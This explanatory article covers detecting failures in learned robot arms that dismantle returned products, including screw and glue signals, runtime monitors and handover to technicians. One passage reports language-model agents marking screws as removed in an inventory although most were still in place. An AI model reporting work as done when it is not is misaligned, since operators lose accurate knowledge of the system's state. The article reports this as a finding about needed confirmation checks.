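# When a learning robot should stop and call a technician: detection, handover and safety in industrial manipulation

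## The task, the robot and the kinds of unfamiliar case

An industrial robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints that carries a tool, such as a gripper or a screwdriver, through a sequence of movements. Factories have long used these arms for work that repeats exactly. Taking used products apart is harder to automate because the products come back in different states. *A Review of Prospects and Opportunities in Disassembly with Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lee, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes firms that have little control over the quality or condition of the used goods they accept, and disassembly work that people still do mostly by hand.

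Robots that use machine learning to control their movements can handle some of this variation. They also fail, sometimes for reasons their trainers did not foresee, and an arm that keeps going can strip a screw or puncture a battery. One remedy is for the robot to stop and call a technician. It has to call often enough to avoid damaging units, but not so often that it wastes the technician's time on units that needed no help.

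### Three ways to choose a movement

The simplest arm replays stored positions. An engineer guides the tool to each screw and saves the joint angles, and the controller repeats them in the same order on every unit. This works as long as every unit sits in the same fixture and holds the same parts, but if a screw is missing, the arm still drives its bit into the empty hole.

Cameras let a robot work on parts that are not precisely positioned. *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that takes apart battery packs lying at any angle on a table. The robot uses cameras to locate the pack and adjusts its movements to match, but the order of work is fixed: pick up the pack, remove the lid and tip out the contents, move the cell holder into place, and extract the cells one by one. The designers set the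 completion condition for each stage in advance. Such a robot can handle a part in an unexpected place, but it can handle an unexpected type of part only if a programmer wrote a branch for it.

The third kind of robot is controlled by a policy instead of movements written by a person. A policy is a learned program, in practice a large neural network, that turns camera images and the robot's own readings into movements. Siemens engineers trained one for a single packing job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany, and reported the work in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). The robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, push it into the free space in a cardboard box and press it flat. The engineers started from a general-purpose policy, π0.5, and trained it further on 2,535 recorded episodes, about ten hours in all.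 They recorded these by teleoperation, in which a person steers the arms from a distance, here using the motion tracking of a virtual-reality headset. The success rate still fell short of the team's hopes, even though there was only one task and the lighting and box were fixed.

### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of people doing the task, and its standard form is behavioural cloning. Each training example pairs an observation o_t (the images and readings at time t) with the action a_t that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over all the examples, which makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. The sum does not measure whether the screw came out, so a policy can match the recorded movements closely and still leave the screw in the housing.

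The amount of data needed is a further difficulty. *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (2026) notes that for a policy working only from raw images and forces, this amount grows combinatorially with the number of possible configurations. Eight screw positions, each holding one of two screw types, give 256 arrangements, even without counting rust or glue.

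Most current policies predict an action chunk, a short series of movements, from a single observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before taking in a new image. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found that chunking greatly increased success rates in simulation. Across 90 manipulation tasks, policies that acted one step at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts at the whole task, and policies that used chunks succeeded in 89.2%. On a tool-hanging task, the figures were 28.0% and 75.2%.

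The drawback of chunking is that the robot moves without feedback until the chunk ends. It chooses every action in the chunk from the observation made at the start. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as running "open loop", a term from control engineering. If the tool slips on the first of ten movements, the robot still makes the other nine unless a separate mechanism halts the arm.

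Small errors also tend to compound in behavioural cloning, a problem that chunks reduce but do not eliminate. A competent person controlled the arm during the demonstrations, so they show the bit over the screw and seldom show it three millimetres to one side. When a small error moves the arm away from the recorded positions, the policy has less relevant data for its next action. That action is likely to be worse and to move the arm further away.

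Zhang and colleagues define compounding error using two quantities. On-expert error measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator reached. Trajectory error measures how far the robot strays when the policy controls it. Errors compound exponentially when, over a run of T steps, trajectory error is at least of the order of C^T times on-expert error, for some C greater than 1. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the loss of single-step policies can grow as 2^H with the number of steps H, while executing actions in chunks of k limits it to the order of (k+1)^(H/k). For twenty steps and chunks of ten, the first expression is about a million and the second is 121.

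These are worst cases, and they are also smooth. When the arm goes almost exactly to its commanded position, the same paper gives growth of H² without chunks and H²/k with them, or 400 and 40. An industrial arm moving through free air comes close to meeting this milder condition. It is less clear whether the condition holds when the bit presses on a screw or the gripper pulls at a lid, because contact then also affects where the tool ends up.

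Lazzati and colleagues traced one such departure to a pause in the demonstrations. People opening a simulated drawer paused at the handle, around step 80, before they pulled. A single-step policy receives nearly the same image throughout the pause, so it cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. It either waits or moves, each with some probability, and so departs from the demonstrated motion and ends up in states outside its training data. Unscrewing has a similar moment, when the bit settles into the screw head. *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* describes the opposite problem, in which cloned policies learned the demonstrators' idle moments and left the robot standing still.

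Physical robots drift in the same way. In some of the failed runs in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, the gripper picked up the bag at a poor angle, and that error led to a failed insertion. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) bases its monitoring method on the premise that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to produce errors from which the policy cannot recover. A single unfamiliar image does not necessarily start this drift.

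### Four units on one bench

Suppose four returned devices arrive at a cell (a guarded workplace with one robot arm) that removes their batteries. Under its learned policy, the arm removes eight screws, lifts the lid and takes out the battery. The policy was trained only on demonstrations with ordinary units, which have eight identical screws, a loose lid and the maker's usual label.

| Unit | What differs | Visible before work starts? | If the robot carries on |
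|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new label on the lid | Yes | The run succeeds |
| B | One screw of another type | Yes | The bit does not fit and the screw stays in |
| C | Glue under the lid | No | The lid stays down or cracks |
| D | Nothing; the tool slips during the work | No | A screw stays in or its head wears away |

A unit is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained. A failure is a run that does not complete the task or that damages something. Either can occur without the other. The robot succeeds on unit A, which is unfamiliar, and fails on unit D, which is familiar.

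Suppose the robot also has a monitor, which is software that checks whether a run is going wrong. This monitor compares the first image of each unit with the training images, computes a score that is higher for a worse match, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It flags at most A and B. A is a false alarm, because that run would have succeeded, and C and D are missed failures. Moving the threshold does not help much. A label covers far more of the picture than a screw head does, so A may well score higher than B, in which case any threshold low enough to catch B also stops the robot for A. No threshold on that score catches C, because its picture is normal.

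*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports tests of an openly available policy on five simulated tasks. The policy failed in 43 of 100 runs even with unaltered images, in 83 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the view, and in none of 100 with shifted colours. The colour result is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images, so it is not enough to conclude that colour changes are harmless or helpful. It does show that altering the image doesn't always cause failure.

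Other evidence suggests that a change like unit A's may not be harmless. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. The robot could still succeed but typically failed. Unit A is harmless because the example stipulates it; a factory would have to test a real label. With unit B, the hope is instead that training on one product will work for its variants. *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as an assumption behind demonstration-based disassembly generally.

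Slips like unit D's also occur. Xu and colleagues show a single policy failing in several ways at the simple job of putting a square on a peg: the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed tilted, or never left the table. Such failures happen partly because many of these policies draw each action chunk at random from a learned distribution, and a poor draw can spoil a run even on a normal unit.

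However, C and D look normal only at the start. Once the gripper has risen without the lid, or the bit is turning beside the screw, the images and forces no longer resemble those of any successful run. Xu and colleagues rely on this difference. Their training data contain only successes, so they treat a failed run as an unfamiliar one and look for the moment when it departs from the rest. The approach works to a useful degree, but it can also mistake unfamiliar successes for failures. When they moved physical robots to unfamiliar starting conditions and kept thresholds set on familiar ones, most of their methods got worse, and at times nearly every successful run set off an alarm. They add that many of those successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps warranted an alarm.

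Whether a case is familiar therefore depends on what the monitor measures and when. Unit C looks normal in camera images before the lift, but its force readings during the lift are unusual. The Stanford thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines the task by its outcome. At each moment, the monitor must use the history of observations and actions so far to classify whether the policy will fail if it continues, and do so as early as possible. By this definition, the monitor should raise an alarm for B, C and D but not for A.

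### From score to handback

An alarm is only the second step in a sequence. On unit C, the gripper pulls but the lid stays down, and the monitor's score passes the threshold and raises the alarm. The next step is to decide whether to continue, try another way or call for help. Another attempt may be enough after a bit slips, but pulling harder on a glued lid may crack it. If the choice is to call for help (the escalation), the arm has to stop in a state that lets a person reach in safely. That protection comes from a safety function, such as an emergency stop. A safety function is a control function that engineers build and certify to a stated reliability, and a learned monitor cannot replace it. Control then passes to the technician (the handover), who frees the lid. When the technician returns control (the handback), the robot resumes work on a unit that has changed while the policy was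 not in control.

Part of this chain already runs in the laboratory. In the system described in *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the robot computes a score before each short stretch of movement. If the score stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive checks, an expert takes over, and the expert's recovery is added to the data for the next round of training. In simulated tests the alarm sounded in 77.9% of failed runs and 8.5% of successful ones, so it missed about one failure in five. In one garment-folding trial, the expert was an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent had already practised on the same robot, and it took over after the alarm and finished the job. Every persistent alarm leads straight to a takeover, with no separate decision about whether to call the expert. This suits a laboratory collecting training data better than a factory paying for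 a technician's time.

### Supervisory control

The division of labour behind this chain, which engineers call supervisory control, is older than robot learning. A computer runs the machine from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, checks on it from time to time and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined this arrangement for underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms.

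In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested supervisory control on tasks that included taking a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the gripper to the nut and lined it up. The computer then gave the nut half a turn, pulled back to check whether it had come free, and repeated until it had. Across the tasks, supervisory control performed better than every form of manual control except one, in which the operator's handle reproduced the forces on the remote arm. That form was slightly faster but more prone to error. A programmer could include the pull-back check because they knew in advance how removing a nut can go wrong. A cloned policy contains no explicit check of this kind, so a monitor has to do the checking.

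The case for keeping a person available is that neither a machine nor its designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, as the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) observed about air traffic control. The technician could approve each step before the robot takes it. On the battery job, that means ten approvals per unit (eight screws, a lid and a battery), nearly all of them routine. Alternatively, the robot could work alone and call only when something is wrong. The technician then spends no time on good units, but learns of a problem only if the robot raises the alarm.

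Asking for approval before a step is the cautious choice for units A and B, because a technician glancing at the screen would accept the label and notice the odd screw. Approval does little for the other two units. The glued lid looks normal when the technician approves the lift, and the tool slips after the technician has approved the unscrewing. Detecting either problem requires measurements taken during the step.

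## What cameras and force sensors reveal about fasteners and adhesives

A disassembly robot can use four kinds of measurement. A camera, often with depth sensing, shows what parts look like and where they are. A force/torque sensor in the wrist measures how hard the tool pushes, pulls and twists. The current in the screwdriver's motor rises roughly with the torque it delivers. The joint angles give the tool's position, so the controller can check whether the tool moved as far as it should have.

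Only the camera is of much use before the tool touches the unit. The table lists the common problems on a job like the battery removal.

| Condition | What a camera can show | What appears during contact | What appears only after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing screw | An empty hole | The bit goes too deep and turns freely | Scratches around the hole |
| Hidden screw | The label or rubber foot on top of it | The lid rises everywhere except there | A crack running out from the screw |
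| Rusted screw | Discolouration, but not how firmly the rust grips | High torque before the screw turns | A worn recess or a snapped screw |
| Stripped head | A worn recess, in a clean close-up | The bit turns but does not rise | Deeper wear and metal filings |
| Seized screw | Often nothing | Torque reaches the tool's limit with no rotation | A worn recess or a snapped screw |
| Substituted screw | A different head, if the heads differ | The bit sits too high or will not seat | A recess chewed up by the wrong bit |
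| Rivet in place of a screw | A smooth head with no recess | The bit skids | Scoring on the lid |
| Clip in place of a screw | A slot or seam, or nothing | The lid bends, then force drops as the clip releases | A broken tab |
| Glued lid or battery | Usually nothing | Force keeps rising and the part stays still | A cracked lid, or a bent or punctured battery |

### Inspection before contact

Cameras can detect some of these problems before any tool moves. In iDEAR, a project at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, optical sensors and 3D cameras scan each computer on arrival, read its label and assess its fasteners. Fraunhofer's *Automated Electronics Disassembly* (2025) describes software that can detect, for example, whether a screw is concealed or rusted. The system stores the result in a digital record of the unit, which also shows whether anyone has dismantled a similar product before.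 The announcement gives no detection or success rates, and when it was published the inspection station and the disassembly robots were still separate demonstrators.

Rust doesn't reliably predict whether a screw will come out, since a screw with a rusty head may come out at once while a clean one with thread-locking compound on it may not move. Hidden screws need a different kind of imaging, and *RAISE* (Liu, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that used X-ray scans to find batteries and screws inside closed products.

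A substituted screw, as on unit B, is a better case for the camera, provided the picture is close enough. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates candidate screws from a distance, then uses a wrist camera to classify head type and any damage. Contact can supply the same information. *Revolutionizing Battery Disassembly* (2024) describes BEAM-1, a mobile robot that combines a depth camera with a force/torque sensor. When its socket does not match the bolt, its planning software adds a tool change and the arm swaps the socket, which works if the right one is in the rack.

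### Torque, rotation and height

When a robot removes a small screw, the bit seats in the head and starts to turn, and torque rises steeply until the screw breaks loose. Torque then falls and stays low while the bit keeps turning and the screw pushes the tool upwards. If the thread rises 0.5 mm per turn, the tool should be 3 mm higher after six turns.

Most screw problems depart from this pattern at a recognisable point. With a seized screw, torque climbs to the tool's limit and the bit does not rotate. With a missing screw, the bit never meets a head at the expected height. With a stripped head, the bit rotates but the tool does not rise, and torque either stays low or shows small peaks as the bit slips from slot to slot.

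A stripped thread in the housing can look almost the same as a stripped screw head, because the screw turns with the bit but does not advance. Torque, rotation and height may not distinguish the two, although a photograph taken afterwards could show whether the head has turned. The difference matters because a better grip on the head helps only when the head is stripped.

Torque alone may not distinguish a bit slipping in a ruined screw head from a screw turning freely, because both can produce a low reading. The angle of rotation or the tool's height can help tell them apart, but Assembly Magazine, a trade publication, notes that only some controlled power tools report the angle.

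Research on these signals goes back decades. In *Diagnostics in disassembly unscrewing operations*, Apley, Seliger and colleagues (1998) classified the conditions that can arise during unscrewing and developed a procedure for detecting which had occurred and choosing what to do next. In *Data-driven Classification of Screwdriving Operations*, Aronson, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) recorded force, torque, motor current, speed and video from 1,862 screwdriving runs. They labelled each run's stages and result by hand and found that particular sequences of stages were associated with particular kinds of failure.

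Assembly lines commonly use a simpler check, in which engineers record the torque-angle curve of a correct fastening and compare each new fastening with it. This works poorly on returned products because no single curve is correct for them. A rusted screw may need twice the usual torque and still come out undamaged, so a monitor that flagged every unusual curve would raise false alarms.

In *Strategies for Dealing with Problems in Robotised Unscrewing Operations* (2021), Huang, Pham and colleagues at the University of Birmingham identified three common failures: the screwdriver misses the head, it slips on the head, or the screw is too tight to remove. Their strategies were to search for the head again, try again to unfasten the screw, or have the robot work with a human operator. They report 100% successful operation. Because the strategies include human help, that figure is the success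 rate of the robot and operator together, not of the robot alone.

The cell that Ruhe and colleagues built also distinguishes kinds of failure. Each operation has its own force limit, checks its result and returns an outcome such as success, blocked, damaged or excessive force. A later stage can then respond to the specific failure, for instance by milling a damaged screw head. The team has not yet published success rates. It found that task logic and camera viewpoints prepared in simulation worked unchanged on the real cell, but force and stiffness settings needed recalibration.

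### Finding a screw and removing it

Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, first took apart the battery pack of a Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric car by hand. The pack is 2.1 m long and weighs about 450 kg. Disassembly took 130 minutes of labour, 98 of them spent on fasteners. They then tested a robot arm on the top cover's fasteners. The arm was mounted on an overhead rail and had a depth camera and a motorised nut-runner. It made 204 removal attempts with each of three methods.

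| Method | Fasteners removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Taught positions: an operator had guided the arm to each fastener | 97% | 24 min |
| One-shot vision: the robot used positions from an initial scan | 57% | 29 min |
| Continuous visual correction: the robot also realigned the tool above each fastener | 83% | 36 min |
| Manual removal, for comparison | 100% | 17 min |

Most of the loss came after the robot had found the fastener, and missed detections explain little of the 57%. On test images, the vision software found about 97% of the battery's parts, and fewer than 8% of its detections were false.

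Poor depth measurement caused some of the failures. A detector draws a box around a screw in a flat image, but the nut-runner needs the screw head's position in space. The depth camera performed badly on reflective surfaces such as the black metal cover. It also produced duplicate detections, so the robot sometimes tried to remove a fastener that did not exist or that it had already removed. Visual correction recovered many of the failed removals by moving the tool until it lined up with the screw in the image. However, the size of each correction depended on the same depth readings, so when these were poor, the tool overshot or undershot and sometimes failed to line up within the permitted number of steps.

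The length of the nut-runner's extension made a bigger difference than the choice between taught positions and one-shot vision. The robot removed 97% of fasteners with a 6-inch extension but only 47% with a 2.5-inch one. The longer extension had more play, so its tip moved in a rough spiral and reached the fastener head even when the arm was slightly off.

The robot also could not detect when it had missed a fastener. It tried each one only once, and Allen and colleagues point out that retrying requires accurate detection of failure. They suggest using the nut-runner's current to detect whether it has engaged. The lack of a check caused a more serious problem in a separate test, where language-model agents had to remove the last five screws and update an inventory. When the agents had to find the right command in a general list of robot services, 11 of 30 trials ended with all five screws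 marked as removed although at most one had come out. All 30 trials succeeded when the agents had a purpose-built command that updated the inventory only after removal was confirmed.

Allen and colleagues consider a 97% success rate sufficient for industrial use, provided that the taught positions still work when the battery's placement varies. That seems generous for a robot that gets one attempt per screw. Their inventory lists 68 parts on the top cover, so at 97% about two would remain in place on an average battery, and one remaining screw can hold a lid down. If each screw succeeds or fails independently, a robot with a 97% rate removes all eight screws on about 79% of units in the battery job described earlier, compared with about 1% for a robot with a 57% rate.

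*Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (Ishikura, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a system for dismantling the outdoor units of air conditioners, which have about 20 screws each. Finding each screw 95% of the time would mean finding all 20 on only 36% of units, so the researchers aimed for at least 99.5% per screw, which would raise that share to about 90%.

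Their camera takes one wide picture of each side from about 1.5 m away. One neural network marks anything that might be a screw, and three more check each candidate and average their results. The software has to locate the centre of the screw's cross slot to within 0.4 mm from a patch 34 pixels square. The team moved each robot through 2,736 points to translate camera positions into arm positions, and corrected for lens distortion and the bending of the arm. The driver has springs and a conical guide that steer the bit into the screw head, and an impact mechanism for seized screws.

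On a test rig with small, controlled tilts, the software found 3,064 of 3,070 screws, or 99.8%. At that rate it would find all 20 screws on about 96% of units. The team then ran the whole system on 120 discarded units from a recycling plant. The system dismantled 72 and failed on 20, and the team excluded the other 28 as units it could not handle.

The published completion rate of 78.3% (72 of 92) leaves out the excluded units. Counting every unit gives 60%. The difference matters because the team set its 75% target to cut labour on the line from 2.0 operators to 0.5, and excluded units still need a person or another process. Some excluded units had severely seized screws. Others had mud in the screw slots, spider webs over them, or covers so bent that the screws sat at the wrong angle. A camera could reveal the dirt and bent covers before work starts, but not how tightly a screw had seized.

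Ishikura and colleagues do not break down the 20 failures by cause, but they report that failed units took 191 seconds on average and successful ones 197. The similar times suggest that the system went through most of its sequence before discharging a unit it could not finish.

But checking each screw during the work takes time. Ishikura and colleagues describe an earlier robot that used force and motor current to confirm that the tool had engaged. It extracted every screw within two attempts but needed 30 to 55 seconds per screw, partly because of those checks and partly because it took a close-up picture each time. At that pace, eight screws would take four to seven minutes. A check that runs while the screw is turning would add much less time than one that makes the arm stop and wait.

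### The force curve of a glued lid

Glue is harder to deal with than a screw because it usually lies out of sight between two parts. A screw has a known location, where the robot can test it with a bit, but glue may cover the whole rim of a lid or a single corner, and the robot generally has to pull on the lid to find out.

The force needed to remove a normal lid gives a baseline. *Planning a Shared Modular Fixture Layout Across Robotic Disassembly Stages* (2026) measured the forces involved in removing components from a screwdriver and a shaver. Mean peak forces ranged from about 5 to 14 newtons, and the load was concentrated between the gripper's first contact and the moment the part came away. The screwdriver and shaver are small appliances, and other products would need their own measurements.

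Suppose a lid weighs 200 g, or about 2 N. The arm lifts it under impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring of chosen stiffness. With a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre, the upward force in newtons is

F = 5 × (commanded lift − actual lift),

with both lifts in millimetres. A normal lid comes free at 10 N. On unit C, the glue holds and the plastic cracks at 40 N.

| Commanded lift | Normal lid | Glued lid |
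|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 5 N, no movement | 5 N, no movement |
| 2 mm | 10 N, comes free | 10 N, no movement |
| 3 mm | 2 N, has risen 2.6 mm | 15 N, no movement |
| 6 mm | 2 N, has risen 5.6 mm | 30 N, no movement |
| 8 mm | 2 N, has risen 7.6 mm | 40 N, cracks |

The two curves are identical until the normal lid comes free. Glue is detectable only because the force doesn't drop at that point, so no force monitor can recognise unit C before the pull reaches the level at which good lids release. The robot then has to detect the problem and stop between 10 N and 40 N, which corresponds to 6 mm of commanded movement, or 0.3 seconds at 20 mm per second. A policy that commits to one-second action chunks could crack the lid before it takes in another observation, so the force check has to run separately and much faster.

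Lifting at 5 mm per second would extend the margin to 1.2 seconds. It would also delay every good unit, since the first 10 mm of the lift would take 2 seconds instead of half a second. That delay is worth accepting if cracked lids or damaged batteries are at all common.

A drop in force is also ambiguous, because force falls whether the lid comes free, the lid cracks or the gripper slips off. The remaining load helps to distinguish these cases. About 2 N means that the whole lid is hanging from the gripper, almost nothing means that the gripper is empty, and something in between suggests a broken piece. The sensor has to resolve a newton or so while the arm moves, which is difficult for a sensor that must also handle large loads. Position provides a second check. *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* uses both kinds of signal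 on the plastic holder around the cells. The robot presses down in 5 mm steps and checks for a stall, then lifts the holder 80 mm and checks for slip.

Force readings can show that a lid is stuck but cannot identify glue as the cause, because a hidden screw or an unreleased clip produces the same rise in force. If one corner holds while the rest rises, the twisting load at the wrist can indicate where the lid is stuck, but not what is holding it. Soft glue makes the readings harder to interpret because it stretches and peels, so the lid creeps upwards while the force stays high. Knowing the type of glue is also not enough to predict how it will separate. Parker's *The Right Amount of Stress*, a manufacturer's paper on the soft fillers used in battery packs, notes that the way a filler fails depends on the surface beneath it as well as on the material.

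There is good evidence that force readings help a policy with this sort of work. Kang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Compliant Object Prying Using Diffusion Policy*, trained a robot to lever household batteries out of their compartments and tested four versions in 120 trials each. The camera-only version succeeded in 39% of trials. Simply adding the force readings to the image data raised this to 48%, and a version that learned how force and image relate reached 96%. The weaker versions often began to pry before the tool was fully in the gap. Force readings can reveal when the tool is fully in, even when the image does not. The paper also shows a failed camera-only run whose force curve differs plainly from that of a successful run.

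*CONTACT* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared a camera alone with a camera plus touch sensors, and touch data represented as a map of forces gave the best overall results, both in simulation and on physical robots.

These results do not carry over directly to unit C. In the prying study, springs or tight casings held the batteries, so enough force in the right direction released them. On a glued lid, more force may be the wrong response. Kang and colleagues had not yet added a force limit, and they warn that a simple cap could lower the success rate by pushing the arm off its planned path.

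### Recognising glue

Very few published studies measure how well robots detect glue. None of the disassembly studies discussed here reports how often a robot recognised an unexpected adhesive, how much force it had applied by then, or how often it mistook a hidden screw for glue. *Redefining End-of-Life* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews automation for used electronics and names adhesives among the things that slow disassembly. Its survey of perception methods includes ways to detect screws, wires, buttons and the positions of parts, but none to detect adhesive.

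The large projects leave the same gap. Fraunhofer lists glued components as an obstacle to non-destructive disassembly, and rusty or stripped screws as unfavourable, but describes no way to sense the glue. ReconCycle, a European project that ran from 2020 to 2024, built a reconfigurable robot cell that removes batteries from smoke detectors and radiator heat meters. *AI-powered robots help tackle Europe’s growing e-waste problem* (Šeruga, 2025) quotes the head of a recycling firm that worked with the project as saying that some lithium batteries arrive soldered or glued in place. The article reports no test of the robots on glued batteries and no results for rusted parts.

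Some systems avoid the problem by assuming the glue is there. Liu and colleagues first tried to remove glued phone batteries by mechanical force alone, but found that this could easily damage the batteries and might start a fire. Because the glue weakens considerably below about −18 °C, they switched to chilling the part that holds the battery and then striking the frame with a swinging hammer. In tests with nitrogen as the coolant, chilling took 30 seconds, and little or no glue remained on the battery.

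Chilling every unit makes sense for phones, where batteries are normally glued in, but less sense for products whose lids are rarely glued. If one unit in fifty had a glued lid, chilling them one at a time would take 25 minutes per glued lid, although chilling several at once would reduce that. For a product like unit C, the practical alternative is to pull gently, watch the force and stop early.

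## How monitors measure that a run is going wrong

A monitor can base its score on camera images, joint and force readings, the policy's planned movements, or the numbers inside the policy's neural network. Methods differ mainly in which of these they use and what they compare them with.

Researchers usually grade monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of failed runs that set off an alarm and the percentage of successful runs that did not. An alarm that always sounds catches every failed run but is wrong on every successful one, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for an alarm that never sounds. Each monitor's score also needs a threshold for triggering the alarm, which engineers commonly set from the scores of successful runs.

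### Distance from familiar observations

One approach is to record successful runs and measure how far the current moment is from them. Most monitors compare embeddings rather than raw pixels, because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel. The policy's image encoder produces an embedding by compressing each picture into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. PCA-kmeans, one of the simpler methods, groups the stored embeddings around 64 centre points and uses the distance from the current embedding to the nearest centre as its score.

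Random network distillation (RND) replaces the centre points with two neural networks. The first, f_T, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on data from successful demonstrations. For an observation O_t and a planned action chunk A_t, the score is

‖f_T(A_t, O_t) − f(A_t, O_t)‖².

The second network can copy the random network's arbitrary outputs well only on data similar to its training data. The gap between their outputs therefore tends to grow on unfamiliar input, so a monitor can use it to help detect such input.

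FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues built, introduced another score of this kind, logpZO. It uses flow matching, a technique in which a network learns to move data towards random noise. Training takes an observation O and a sample of noise Z, and blends them as O[s] = O + s(Z − O), where s runs from 0 to 1. The network f learns the direction from one to the other:

f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.

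During a run, the monitor takes a single full step from the new observation, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), and uses ‖Ẑ‖² as the score. Because the noise averages zero, the network's best single-step output for a familiar observation is close to −O, so Ẑ is close to zero. If a familiar observation were the number 3, the network might output −2.9, for a score of 0.01. For an unfamiliar 9, it might output −5, for a score of 16. In effect, logpZO and RND both measure a network's error on a task it was trained on only with familiar data.

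Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two physical ones. In simulation, robots put a square nut on a peg, passed a hammer between two arms, moved a can between bins and assembled a frame with a hanging tool. The researchers created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 cm partway through a run. For each simulated task, they tested one type of policy on 1,000 ordinary runs and 2,000 with the moved camera, and a slower type on 125 ordinary runs and 250 with the moved camera. The physical two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, with 20 or 50 test runs per condition.

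The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These averages are higher than a factory should expect, because it has to choose a score before it knows which will do best. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 physical ones. On average, it raised alarms before a typical successful run would have ended, and it took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute on a workstation graphics card.

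On the battery job, scores like these would probably react to the new label on unit A, because they measure unfamiliarity rather than failure. Agia reports a simulation in which a policy for closing boxes succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors based on embedding distance raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

Unit B is harder to predict because one odd screw head may barely change the embedding. Unit C would look unfamiliar only during the lift, and unit D only if the slip showed up in the images or robot readings. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Those readings may barely change when a bit slips off a screw.

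### Matching the whole run to demonstrations

A single odd image may mean little, so another approach is to compare everything the robot has done so far with complete demonstrations. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and call a person when a monitor named FLOAT raises an alarm. FLOAT compares runs using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding how to move one distribution of weight onto another with the least total movement.

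Each moment of the run so far carries an equal share of weight, and each moment of a demonstration has to receive an equal share. Moving weight from moment j of the run to moment i of the demonstration costs c(i, j), which is larger when the two embeddings differ more. (The paper defines this cost as cosine similarity, but a cost has to fall as the match improves, so it presumably means cosine distance.) With μ_ij as the weight moved, the cost for demonstration n is

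λ_n = min over μ of Σ_i Σ_j μ_ij c(i, j),

and the score is the smallest λ_n over all the demonstrations. A run therefore has to resemble only one of them.

Suppose a demonstration spends half its time unscrewing and half lifting. Images within a phase match perfectly, and moving weight between phases adds 0.4 per unit to the score. A finished run with the same split scores zero. A run that spends 80% of its time unscrewing must have the extra 30% of its weight matched to lifting, so it scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, even though the only problem was that a screw took longer. An unfinished run is matched against whole demonstrations, so its score depends on how far the robot has got as well as on whether it has made a mistake.

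Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on a physical arm with four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they used 30 runs to set the threshold and 30 more to test it, retraining the policy between rounds. They report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across the four tasks, more than 20 percentage points above the best earlier method they tried.

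However, their detailed results for two of the tasks are hard to square with that average.

| Task | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs without one | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 97.8% | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| Hanging a mug | 78.0% | 82.5% | 80.2% |

The four tasks cannot average 95%, because the other two would have to average 102.6%. Perfect scores on both would bring the average to 93.7%. That might pass for "nearly 95%", but it would require no missed failures and no false alarms in any towel or mango test. The two sets of figures more likely come from different runs or settings. Yu and colleagues do not reconcile them, so the mug result is the safer guide for a job that requires precise positioning.

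If 10 runs in 100 fail, the marble figures imply about 10 correct alarms and 8 false ones. The mug figures imply about 8 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so two in three calls would be unnecessary.

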